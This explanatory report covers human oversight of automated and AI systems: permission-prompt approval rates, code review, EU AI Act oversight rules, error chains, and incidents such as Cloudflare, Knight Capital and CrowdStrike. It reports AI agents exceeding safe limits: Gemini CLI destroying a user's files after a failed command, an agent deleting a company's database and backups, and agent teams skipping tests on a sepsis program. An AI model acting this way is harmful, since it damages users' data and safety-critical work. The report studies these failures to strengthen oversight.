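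### Commands and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, but the figure alone is weak evidence of that because most commands are probably safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. The experiment with planted commands is much stronger evidence because the right response to those commands was to refuse them.

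The difference between commands and plans may arise because plans are easier for users to review. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and users can compare it with what they wanted. A permission prompt interrupts them mid-task, perhaps for the hundredth time that day, and they have to work out the effects of a technical command. But a user who rejects a plan has not necessarily caught a mistake. They may prefer another approach, and plans may need changing far more often than commands do.

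The contrast is still a reason to ask people for fewer approvals, and to ask about things they can judge. A user could approve the plan and then review only the commands that might do lasting damage. Approving the plan alone would not be enough, because a sensible plan to delete old test files can still lead to a command that deletes the wrong folder. Anthropic recommends that users keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

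By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. People may turn off an approval step that interrupts them too often, so it may protect them less than its catch rate implies.

### The cost of one catch

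A reviewer with a low catch rate spends a lot of time per catch. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that a reviewer spends five seconds on each prompt. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the reviewer must read about 7,350 prompts to catch one dangerous one, which takes about ten hours. The table shows the same calculation for the early and late catch rates in Anthropic's study.

| Catch rate | Prompts read per catch | Hours per catch | Dangers approved per catch |
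|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17% | 5,900 | 8 | 5 |
| 13.6% | 7,350 | 10 | 6 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 28 | 19 |

Spending ten hours of review per catch may still be worthwhile. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, each catch costs about $600, far less than losing a company's customer database. A catch can also prevent later damage if the organisation uses it to block similar commands automatically.

But a reviewer might catch more in the same time by looking at fewer prompts for longer. Suppose that a simple rule picks out 50 of every 1,000 prompts, including the dangerous one, and that the reviewer spends a minute on each. That takes 50 minutes per 1,000 prompts, compared with 83 minutes for a five-second look at all of them. If the closer look catches half of the dangerous prompts, each catch takes 100 minutes of review instead of ten hours. The weakness of this arrangement is that no person would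 see the dangerous prompts the rule missed, even though missing a fifth of them would raise the review time per catch only to 125 minutes.

### Code review when output doubles

Code review is another approval step, and it gives reviewers more information and time than a permission prompt. A developer proposes a code change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of code changes. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

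Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that were reverts (reversals of earlier changes) fell slightly. The company's total volume of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
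| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The stable revert share is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the remaining human reviews were good. Perhaps reviewers' comments had rarely prevented serious faults, so having fewer comments did little harm. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the code arrived with fewer faults. More faults may also have got through without being reverted. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change rather than patch it, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss some defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain.

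The number of reverted changes can also grow even when their share of all changes does not. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 as developers used more AI, while all changes rose by a factor of 1.8. The company was therefore undoing more changes, though they made up a smaller share of its output.

Approval without a comment is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. The decline in commenting affected the company's whole review process, not just reviews of AI-written code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

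*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline across 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Part of this fall may be due to longer changes, since a reviewer who writes two comments on every change writes fewer per line when the changes are longer.

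### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two people must confirm a match, so one person can block it, unlike in a majority vote.

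The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias in the Act, and they believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name one explicitly. They object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls the reviewers' workload and working conditions. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but not to enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

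Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that make automation bias less likely, rather than let providers simply add a warning about it. They also caution against overcorrection, in which people reject good outputs because the system has made them suspicious.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and giving people the ability to intervene doesn't ensure they will. Eighty-six percent of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, even though it was on the screen and they had a working way to refuse it.

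These requirements have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they will apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

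### Can oversight rules legitimise faulty systems?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms and identified two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies still make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because having a reviewer creates a false sense of security. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for the harm, while frontline staff get the blame.

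In a hypothetical example, an agency is considering a system that makes 1,000 harmful errors a year before human review. The agency would tolerate 200 errors but not 1,000. It adopts the system because it expects reviewers to stop 90% of the errors, leaving 100. If they stop only 13.6%, 864 errors remain, and the agency has adopted a system it would have rejected had it known how few errors reviewers would stop.

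Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to support any planned human oversight with evidence that it works, rather than simply remove the reviewers. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

Sterz and colleagues are more optimistic about human reviewers. They cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and research on designs that make this easier. In one design, the system produces a short list of answers that is very likely to contain the right one. If the list has only one answer, the system acts alone; otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On some tasks, limiting people's choices in this way made the final decisions more accurate. This evidence counters the claim that oversight cannot work, but it does not address Green's complaint about policies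 that rely on oversight without testing whether it works. Under the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, a person without enough power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome, which supports Green's point about blame.

Whether an oversight rule does harm depends largely on what an agency would do without it. If the agency would abandon the algorithm, the rule allows errors that would not otherwise happen. If it would use the algorithm anyway, without review, even reviewers who stop 13.6% of the errors make people safer. The evidence Green demands helps in both cases, because the agency learns how weak the review is before relying on it.

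That evidence will be harder to collect for some decisions than for others. A dental practice can plant false cancellations and count how many its receptionists catch, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that many oversight decisions have no agreed right answer. If a reviewer accepts an algorithm's ranking of two university applicants, there may be no way to tell whether the reviewer missed an error or agreed with a reasonable judgement.

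## How do errors pass from one software system to the next?

An error usually passes from one software system to the next because the receiving program checks the form of the data but not whether the data is true. The booking program at the dental practice could confirm that the slot on the 14th was empty, but it had no way to tell a real cancellation from a false one.

Validation automatically tests data before a program uses it. It typically checks type, length and format, so a program will reject the 31st of February but accept the wrong day in March.

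*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a measurement that looks the same whether the system is working or failing. Of 36 incidents in public records, Bajaj classed 53% as silent because they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The collection cannot include failures that nobody noticed, so the 53% is not a rate for AI failures in general. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known type of monitor would have caught if it had been in place, and puts many of the deployment failures in the second group.

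Developers also tend to trust data from their own organisation's systems. They write careful checks for what strangers type into web forms, because it may be malicious, and often skip those checks for files from other internal programs. This saves time while those programs work properly, but when one goes wrong, the program receiving its files accepts the faulty data.

Another difficulty is that AI output is often uncertain. A speech-recognition model may give a word a probability of 62%, but a database field usually stores only the word, and without the probability a guess looks the same as a fact. The record of where a value came from is often lost at the same point, so an official deciding on someone's benefits may be unable to tell a reported income from an estimated one.

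### A wrong allergy in three systems

Suppose a patient leaves her dental practice a message saying she is not allergic to penicillin, and the transcription program misses the word "not". The practice's software copies the allergy into her record. Months later, a third program uses the record to fill in a hospital referral.

| System | Entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription program | "I'm allergic to penicillin" (62% confidence) | The word "not" |
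| Practice's patient record | Penicillin allergy: yes | The confidence score and the link to the recording |
| Hospital referral | Known penicillin allergy, reported by dentist | The fact that no dentist asked her |

The entry looks more authoritative at each stage, although nobody has added any evidence. A surgeon who would have questioned a transcription marked with 62% confidence has little reason to question a dentist's report, and may choose a less suitable antibiotic as a result.

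The hospital then sends the practice a letter that lists the allergy. The practice now appears to have confirmation from a second institution, but both records come from the same misheard sentence. If the receptionist later corrects the practice's record, the hospital's copy stays wrong.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a record that links the source data to each decision, each action and the effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. With such a record, the surgeon could see where the recorded allergy came from, and the practice could see which copies to correct.

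### The arithmetic of unverified chains

Nagaraj and Lee's calculation for an agent's unreviewed steps also applies to a chain of programs. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

| Reliability of each step | All 10 steps right | All 50 steps right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
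| 95% | 60% | 8% |

For a 50-step chain to be right 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 5,000 runs.

The table assumes that nothing corrects errors. A check after every step that caught and fixed 90% of errors would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step, and 95% of runs would be right. A single check of the same quality at the end would miss errors in about 4% of runs, slightly fewer than the 5% that would be wrong with a check after every step. But it would reject more than a third of runs after the system had completed every step and might already have sent messages or spent money.

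If each step in a 50-step chain fails on 1% of inputs and the errors are independent, about 60% of runs are right. Errors in real chains are rarely independent, so the share can be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 99%, if all the steps fail on the same inputs. When errors cluster in the same runs, the chain is more reliable than it would be if they were independent.

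Correlated errors do more damage when one system is supposed to check another. If two programs are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. If they fail on the same cases, both will be wrong in one case in 100, and the second program will catch none of the first one's errors.

Language models often fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the errors had been independent,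 the vote would probably have beaten the best model unless most of the others were very weak.

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.827, or about 0.65 when extreme questions were given less weight. At 0.65, averaging 15 equally accurate models improves an estimate only about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones. Unlike in the 2025 study, errors were not clearly more correlated between models from the same family. The correlated errors could come from similar training text or from features of the questions.

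### The Cloudflare outage

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. It affected services including X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the monitoring company ThousandEyes. The fault was in ordinary software that supplied data to a machine-learning model, not in the model.

Cloudflare's model scores each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot. A file lists the traits of a request, called "features", that the model uses to calculate the score. A database query produces a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of attack.

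Cloudflare (2025) explains in its post-mortem that engineers changed the database's permissions that morning. The query did not specify a database, because until then it had access to only one. After the change, it also returned duplicate entries from another. The model normally used about 60 features, but the resulting file had more than 200, which was the limit for the programs reading it.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
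|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers reduce the impact by routing two services around the new software |
| 13:37 | They focus on restoring an earlier version of the file |
| 14:24 | They stop the system from producing new files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the network and most traffic recovers |
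| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The main disruption lasted about three hours, and full recovery took more than five and a half. The engineers were slow to find the cause partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. The permissions change was reaching the database gradually, so the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. The engineers at first suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence.

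Cloudflare released the change that caused the fault in stages, but this didn't contain the damage because every bad file went to the whole network at once. A staged release has to cover the changed system's outputs as well as the change itself.

Two versions of Cloudflare's traffic software read the file and failed in different ways. The newer version crashed, much as Windows computers had after a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. The second failure affected fewer customers, but it was a silent error of the kind Bajaj describes. If all traffic had gone through the older version, Cloudflare might have taken longer to notice the problem.

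Cloudflare promised four changes. It would check its own generated configuration files as strictly as user input, and add more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network. It would also stop error reports from overwhelming its systems, and review how each part of its traffic software responds to errors. The first change would help keep its systems from accepting a bad file, and the second would help Cloudflare limit the damage faster. None of the four explicitly requires Cloudflare to try a new feature file on a small part of the network first, a step that would have delayed the detector's response to new attacks.

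### Access rules in Lovable applications

The company Lovable lets people build web applications by describing them to an AI system. Many of these applications store their data with another company, Supabase, and use row-level security, a set of rules about which users may read or change each row of a database. The database enforces these rules but cannot detect whether they match what the application's owner intended.

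In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports that he and a colleague scanned 1,645 Lovable applications in March 2025 and found inadequate access rules in 170, or about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and the keys to paid services. Palmer works for Replit, a competitor, and chose applications from Lovable's own showcase, so the percentage may not hold for all Lovable applications. The scan covered only home pages, so it could have missed flaws on other pages.

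In April 2025 Lovable added a security scanner. According to Palmer, it checked whether an access rule existed but not whether the rule was correct. An application with an incorrect rule could therefore pass, and a user who saw it pass would have had less reason to look further.

In February 2026, Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found a separate flaw in one educational application that Lovable had featured. Its access check was inverted, so it let in people who had not logged in and blocked those who had. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the application exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Strangers could also delete accounts and send bulk emails, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*.

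Khan wrote only that the error "might have slipped through AI code generation without proper review", so the origin of the faulty line is uncertain. A scanner that checks only whether a rule exists would not detect that the rule is inverted. Two tests would have exposed the error, one requesting a private record without logging in and the other requesting one's own record after logging in.

Lovable and its critics disagree about who should run such tests. The vulnerability record for Palmer's finding, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates the flaw as critical but includes Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. In Albergotti's *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (2025), Replit's chief executive replies that novices cannot be expected to audit security settings. His company has a commercial interest in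 saying so, but the point is sound, because Lovable advertised to people with no technical training and told them it would keep their applications secure even if they knew nothing about security.

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other assets built with Lovable, Replit and two other services. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the services made applications public by default, so users could publish company data without deciding to.

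### Why teams of AI agents check less

Errors can also go unchecked when several AI agents build parts of the same system. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. Each team used one of five Anthropic models, and the researchers typically ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

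In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half of the cases. The agents had to decide how far to exceed the budget.

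Programs built by teams of agents running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

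Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they found it. Agents in teams mostly kept to their own parts of the code. Across all five models, single agents had an estimated 24-point advantage, which shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

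This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome. That could have influenced its judgements, even though it had to quote evidence for each one. The link was also weaker in the news task, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

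The researchers then tried several ways to make the teams safer. The table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team in the sepsis task, averaged across models.

| Change to the team | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document | 15 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It did not make agents test more, and the researchers infer that it made them more cautious within their own parts. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy in both software tasks, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

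Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. This may be because each reviewer approved one part at a time, and because all eight coders shared the responsibility, so each could still leave the final test to someone else. The study covers only Anthropic's models, so teams running on other companies' models may respond differently.

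### Checks between systems

The most direct way to stop a false value is to compare it with an independent second source. A source is independent only if its evidence has a different origin, so the penicillin allergy can be confirmed by asking the patient but not by checking the hospital's letter. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, a software library for training language models, that corrupted training while the usual measurements looked normal. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. For AI-written code, running the program on real cases is usually a more independent check than asking a second model to read it, because the two models may share a misconception.

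Plausibility limits take less work. A program can reject a value outside a sensible range, or pause when something changes unusually fast. The dental practice's software might stop if it found three times the normal number of cancellations in one day. This would catch a widespread fault but not a single false cancellation, which looks like a real one.

Software that enforces a limit also needs a safe way to handle input that exceeds it. Cloudflare's software had a limit of 200 features, but the newer version crashed when it loaded a file with more. It could have rejected the file, kept using the previous one and alerted an engineer. Engineers eventually ended the main disruption by restoring an earlier file. But old data is not always a safe substitute. A bot detector can probably manage with a file that is an hour old, but a hospital that keeps using an old medication list may miss a drug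 that a patient started yesterday.

A program that treats internal data like outside input applies these checks even to data from a colleague's program. A program that receives AI output should also require the confidence score and a record of where the value came from, and restrict what it does with an unconfirmed value. The practice could record "penicillin allergy: from voicemail, unconfirmed", and its referral program could be set not to describe the allergy as known until staff had asked the patient. The warning will reach the surgeon only if the hospital's system has a field for it.

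## Why can automated actions often not be undone?

Automated actions often cannot be undone because nobody kept what is needed to reverse them, such as a copy of the old data, or because the effects have already reached people outside the system. Some actions also finish before anyone can react. Most of these obstacles are in place before the mistake happens, so even a quick and competent response may fail.

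### Missing copies and lost backups

In the simplest case, an action cannot be undone because nobody saved the prior state. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a man who asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files one at a time to a folder that did not exist, which destroyed them.

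When the man asked the agent to reverse this, it had no copies to restore, and it had recorded the files as being in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that an agent may be a poor choice to repair its own mistakes, because whatever misled it the first time can mislead it again. The story comes from one user's post, which is no longer online.

Tools that do save the prior state may save only part of it. Claude Code creates a checkpoint, a saved copy it can return to, at every user prompt. But according to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding does not restore files changed by shell commands, or most edits by subagents (helper agents the main agent starts). The move commands in the Gemini case were also shell commands. Claude Code keeps file copies for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes those copies after about 30 days.

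Undo commands can also restore less than users expect. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. That method did not fully restore a merge that was in progress.

A backup is useful only if the mistake that destroys the original cannot also destroy the backup. If a dental practice keeps its nightly backups in the same folder as its appointment diary, one command can delete both. When an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, it also deleted the backups stored with the database.

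### Effects on other people

Rollback does not undo effects outside the system, such as a text message that a patient has already read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes pairing each action that has side effects with a compensating action, but acknowledges that some side effects cannot be compensated.

In other cases, reversal is possible but would destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a file after someone else had also edited it. Restoring a saved copy of the original text erased the later edit. A more careful method, which merged the versions, kept the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph but left the conflict unresolved if the edits overlapped.

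A similar problem occurred in a database test. Removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had later added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared the two versions would have reported a perfect recovery. These tests were small and artificial, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

A person may also know how to reverse an action but lack the authority to do it. If a payment program sends a customer's money to a stranger, the bank's records show what to restore, but the customer has no authority to take the money back from the stranger's account.

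### Mistakes found too late

A stop button helps only while the action is still running. If the dental software sends 10,000 texts at 100 a second, it finishes in 100 seconds, so a receptionist who notices the mistake after two minutes cannot stop any of them.

Mistakes whose effects build up slowly can be hard to undo because they influence many later decisions. Suppose an AI assistant wrongly notes that a patient owes the practice money. Over the next six months, it refuses her two appointments, sends her payment reminders and refers her to a debt collector. Staff can delete the note in seconds, but if the assistant did not record which decisions relied on it, they may not find all the decisions that need correcting.

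*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep information from one task to the next. It argues that every action should carry a link to the records that justified it, so that someone who discovers a bad record needs to review only the decisions based on it. Agents often lose these links when they condense old records into summaries. The false debt may also survive in a summary after staff delete the original note.

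### Three kinds of rollback

Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" in the research they reviewed. Of 435 works, 27 (6%) described a way to do it, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The share describing rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026. These figures cover a selection of research and don't measure how many commercial agents can undo their actions. None of the works reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded or what it cost.

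The 27 works cover three different operations, which the table illustrates with the dental practice.

| Kind of rollback | What it reverses | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | A stored fact or decision | Removing a false note about a debt | Actions based on the note remain |
| Workflow | A task that stopped partway | Restoring an old appointment after failing to book a new one | Each completed step needs an action that offsets it |
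| External effect | A consequence outside the system | Recovering a payment from a supplier | Others must cooperate, or reversal may be impossible |

Reversing external effects is the hardest of the three and often the most important. Ding and colleagues think 27 is almost certainly too high a count of the works that can do it.

Workflow rollback often uses a "saga", which divides a long task into steps and gives each step a compensating action. For example, an agent that has booked a flight might cancel it if it cannot find a hotel. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that one such system, SagaLLM, relies on a language model to choose the compensating action and fill in its details. The compensating action can therefore contain the same kinds of error as the original action.

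### Why restoring an agent does not restore the world

Restoring an AI agent to a checkpoint resets its records but does not undo what it did outside its own system. Suppose an agent pays a $900 invoice at 10:05 and crashes a minute later, and an engineer restores its 10:00 checkpoint. The supplier has the money, but the restored records no longer show the payment, so the agent pays again.

*ACRFence* (2026) identifies this as a form of the "output commit problem", a classic difficulty in computing. A system can return to an earlier state but cannot take back output it has already released.

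Payment services often prevent duplicate payments by ignoring repeated requests. This works if a restarted program sends exactly the same request, as conventional software usually does. A language model may write the request slightly differently the second time, and the service then treats it as a new payment. In the *ACRFence* experiments, restored agents produced different requests, which got past this kind of protection. Ding and colleagues add that a restored agent may reuse a single-use permission, such as a manager's approval for one payment.

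One remedy is to record external effects outside the checkpoint. The restored agent then receives the result of the first payment instead of making a second. This prevents a duplicate payment, but if the first payment was a mistake, the company still has to ask for its money back.

### Knight Capital

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's trading software, which did not use AI, made millions of unwanted trades. The fullest account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

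Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Knight had updated this program for a scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was opening that morning. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005, engineers had moved the function that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and they had not tested Power Peg again.

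A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, so Power Peg stayed on that server. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but the scheme was not yet open, so the early stages were unlikely to reveal the fault.

From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

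When trading began, Power Peg on the eighth server sent orders without stopping. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell.

Engineers looked for the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse because the earlier software still contained Power Peg, and new orders still carried the switch that activated it. The earlier software had been safe only while nobody used that switch.

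Disconnecting the program from the market would have stopped the trading even if nobody understood the cause. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to do this.

Stopping the program could not reverse the completed trades, because each one had another party, and Knight did not have the authority to cancel them. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* describes rules under which exchanges cancelled trades only if the price was far enough from a reference price, which meant at least 10% for shares costing $25 or less. The NYSE found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*.

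Knight then asked the SEC for an exemption that would have reduced the number of mistaken trades it had to cover. Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported that the SEC refused, although Knight's chief executive said that "by any definition this was an error". The newspaper also reported that exchanges had cancelled nearly 21,000 trades after the "flash crash" of May 2010. The SEC had since become stricter. Whether a trade could be reversed therefore depended on the rules as much as on the technology.

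Knight could only compensate for the trades by selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold. Its own orders had moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) attributed the losses largely to the offsetting sales, in which Knight sold overvalued shares back into the market at lower prices.

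### CrowdStrike

In July 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update to its Falcon security software after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive the correction. The update consisted of ordinary configuration data and was separate from Falcon's AI models.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of Falcon. One part defined 21 inputs for a certain type of update, but another supplied only 20. Tests had not revealed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. The 19 July update was the first to require a specific value there. Falcon tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

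An automated validator had approved the update, but it also assumed 21 inputs, so it could not detect the mismatch. CrowdStrike wrote in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) that it had relied on a stress test in March, trust in the validator and the success of earlier updates. None of this evidence showed what would happen when a computer loaded the new file, so the company had accepted the update unchecked.

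| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the update |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | It withdraws the update |
| 29 July, 5 p.m. Pacific time | About 99% of Windows sensors are online, compared with before the update |

More than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That is about 100,000 for every minute the update was available.

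Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected afterwards. CrowdStrike also had a good earlier version and the authority to distribute it, but the affected computers had to download it. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so that it can catch malware that also starts early, and some computers kept crashing before the download finished. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a workaround to carry out themselves.

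The 99% figure means nearly full recovery, because the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week. It does not show how long a typical computer was out of use or whether its owner recovered from the disruption.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These protections did not cover configuration updates, which the company designed for "operational speed". If it had first sent the update to 1% of the affected devices and waited for the results, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike later began releasing these updates in stages, gave customers more control over when to receive them, and promised to test whether it could roll them back.

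### Why organisations neglect reversal

To be able to undo changes, organisations have to store old versions, practise restoring them and release changes more slowly, all before anything fails. The benefit is avoiding or reducing a future loss, which is hard to see in a budget.

Suppose that backups cost a company $20,000 a year. Each year there is a 5% chance of a deletion that would cost $1 million, and the backups would recover 80% of that. The backups therefore save $40,000 a year on average, twice what they cost. Yet a manager who stays for five years has a 77% chance of never needing them. The manager could report savings of $100,000 over those five years by cancelling the backups, and would probably leave before the decision did any visible harm.

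Srivastava and Sah argue that companies spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight. In their analysis, a company should divide its budget so that an extra dollar spent on either would reduce the expected loss by the same amount. They provide no spending data, so their claim about what companies spend is plausible but unproven. Companies may be especially likely to neglect tools for undoing actions, because a better model improves the product every day, while a better backup helps only after a failure.

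Even after a costly failure, a company may fix only the immediate problem. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. The firm changed that system and added a checklist item. According to the SEC, it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Speed adds to the problem because it is often the reason for automating. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that Knight appears to have timed its update for the opening of the exchange's new scheme. The SEC had approved the scheme only a month earlier, and Knight could have lost business by delaying. But the exchange had published the details the previous October, and Knight's rivals did not seem to have similar problems. The deadline may have increased the pressure on Knight without making the mistake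 inevitable.

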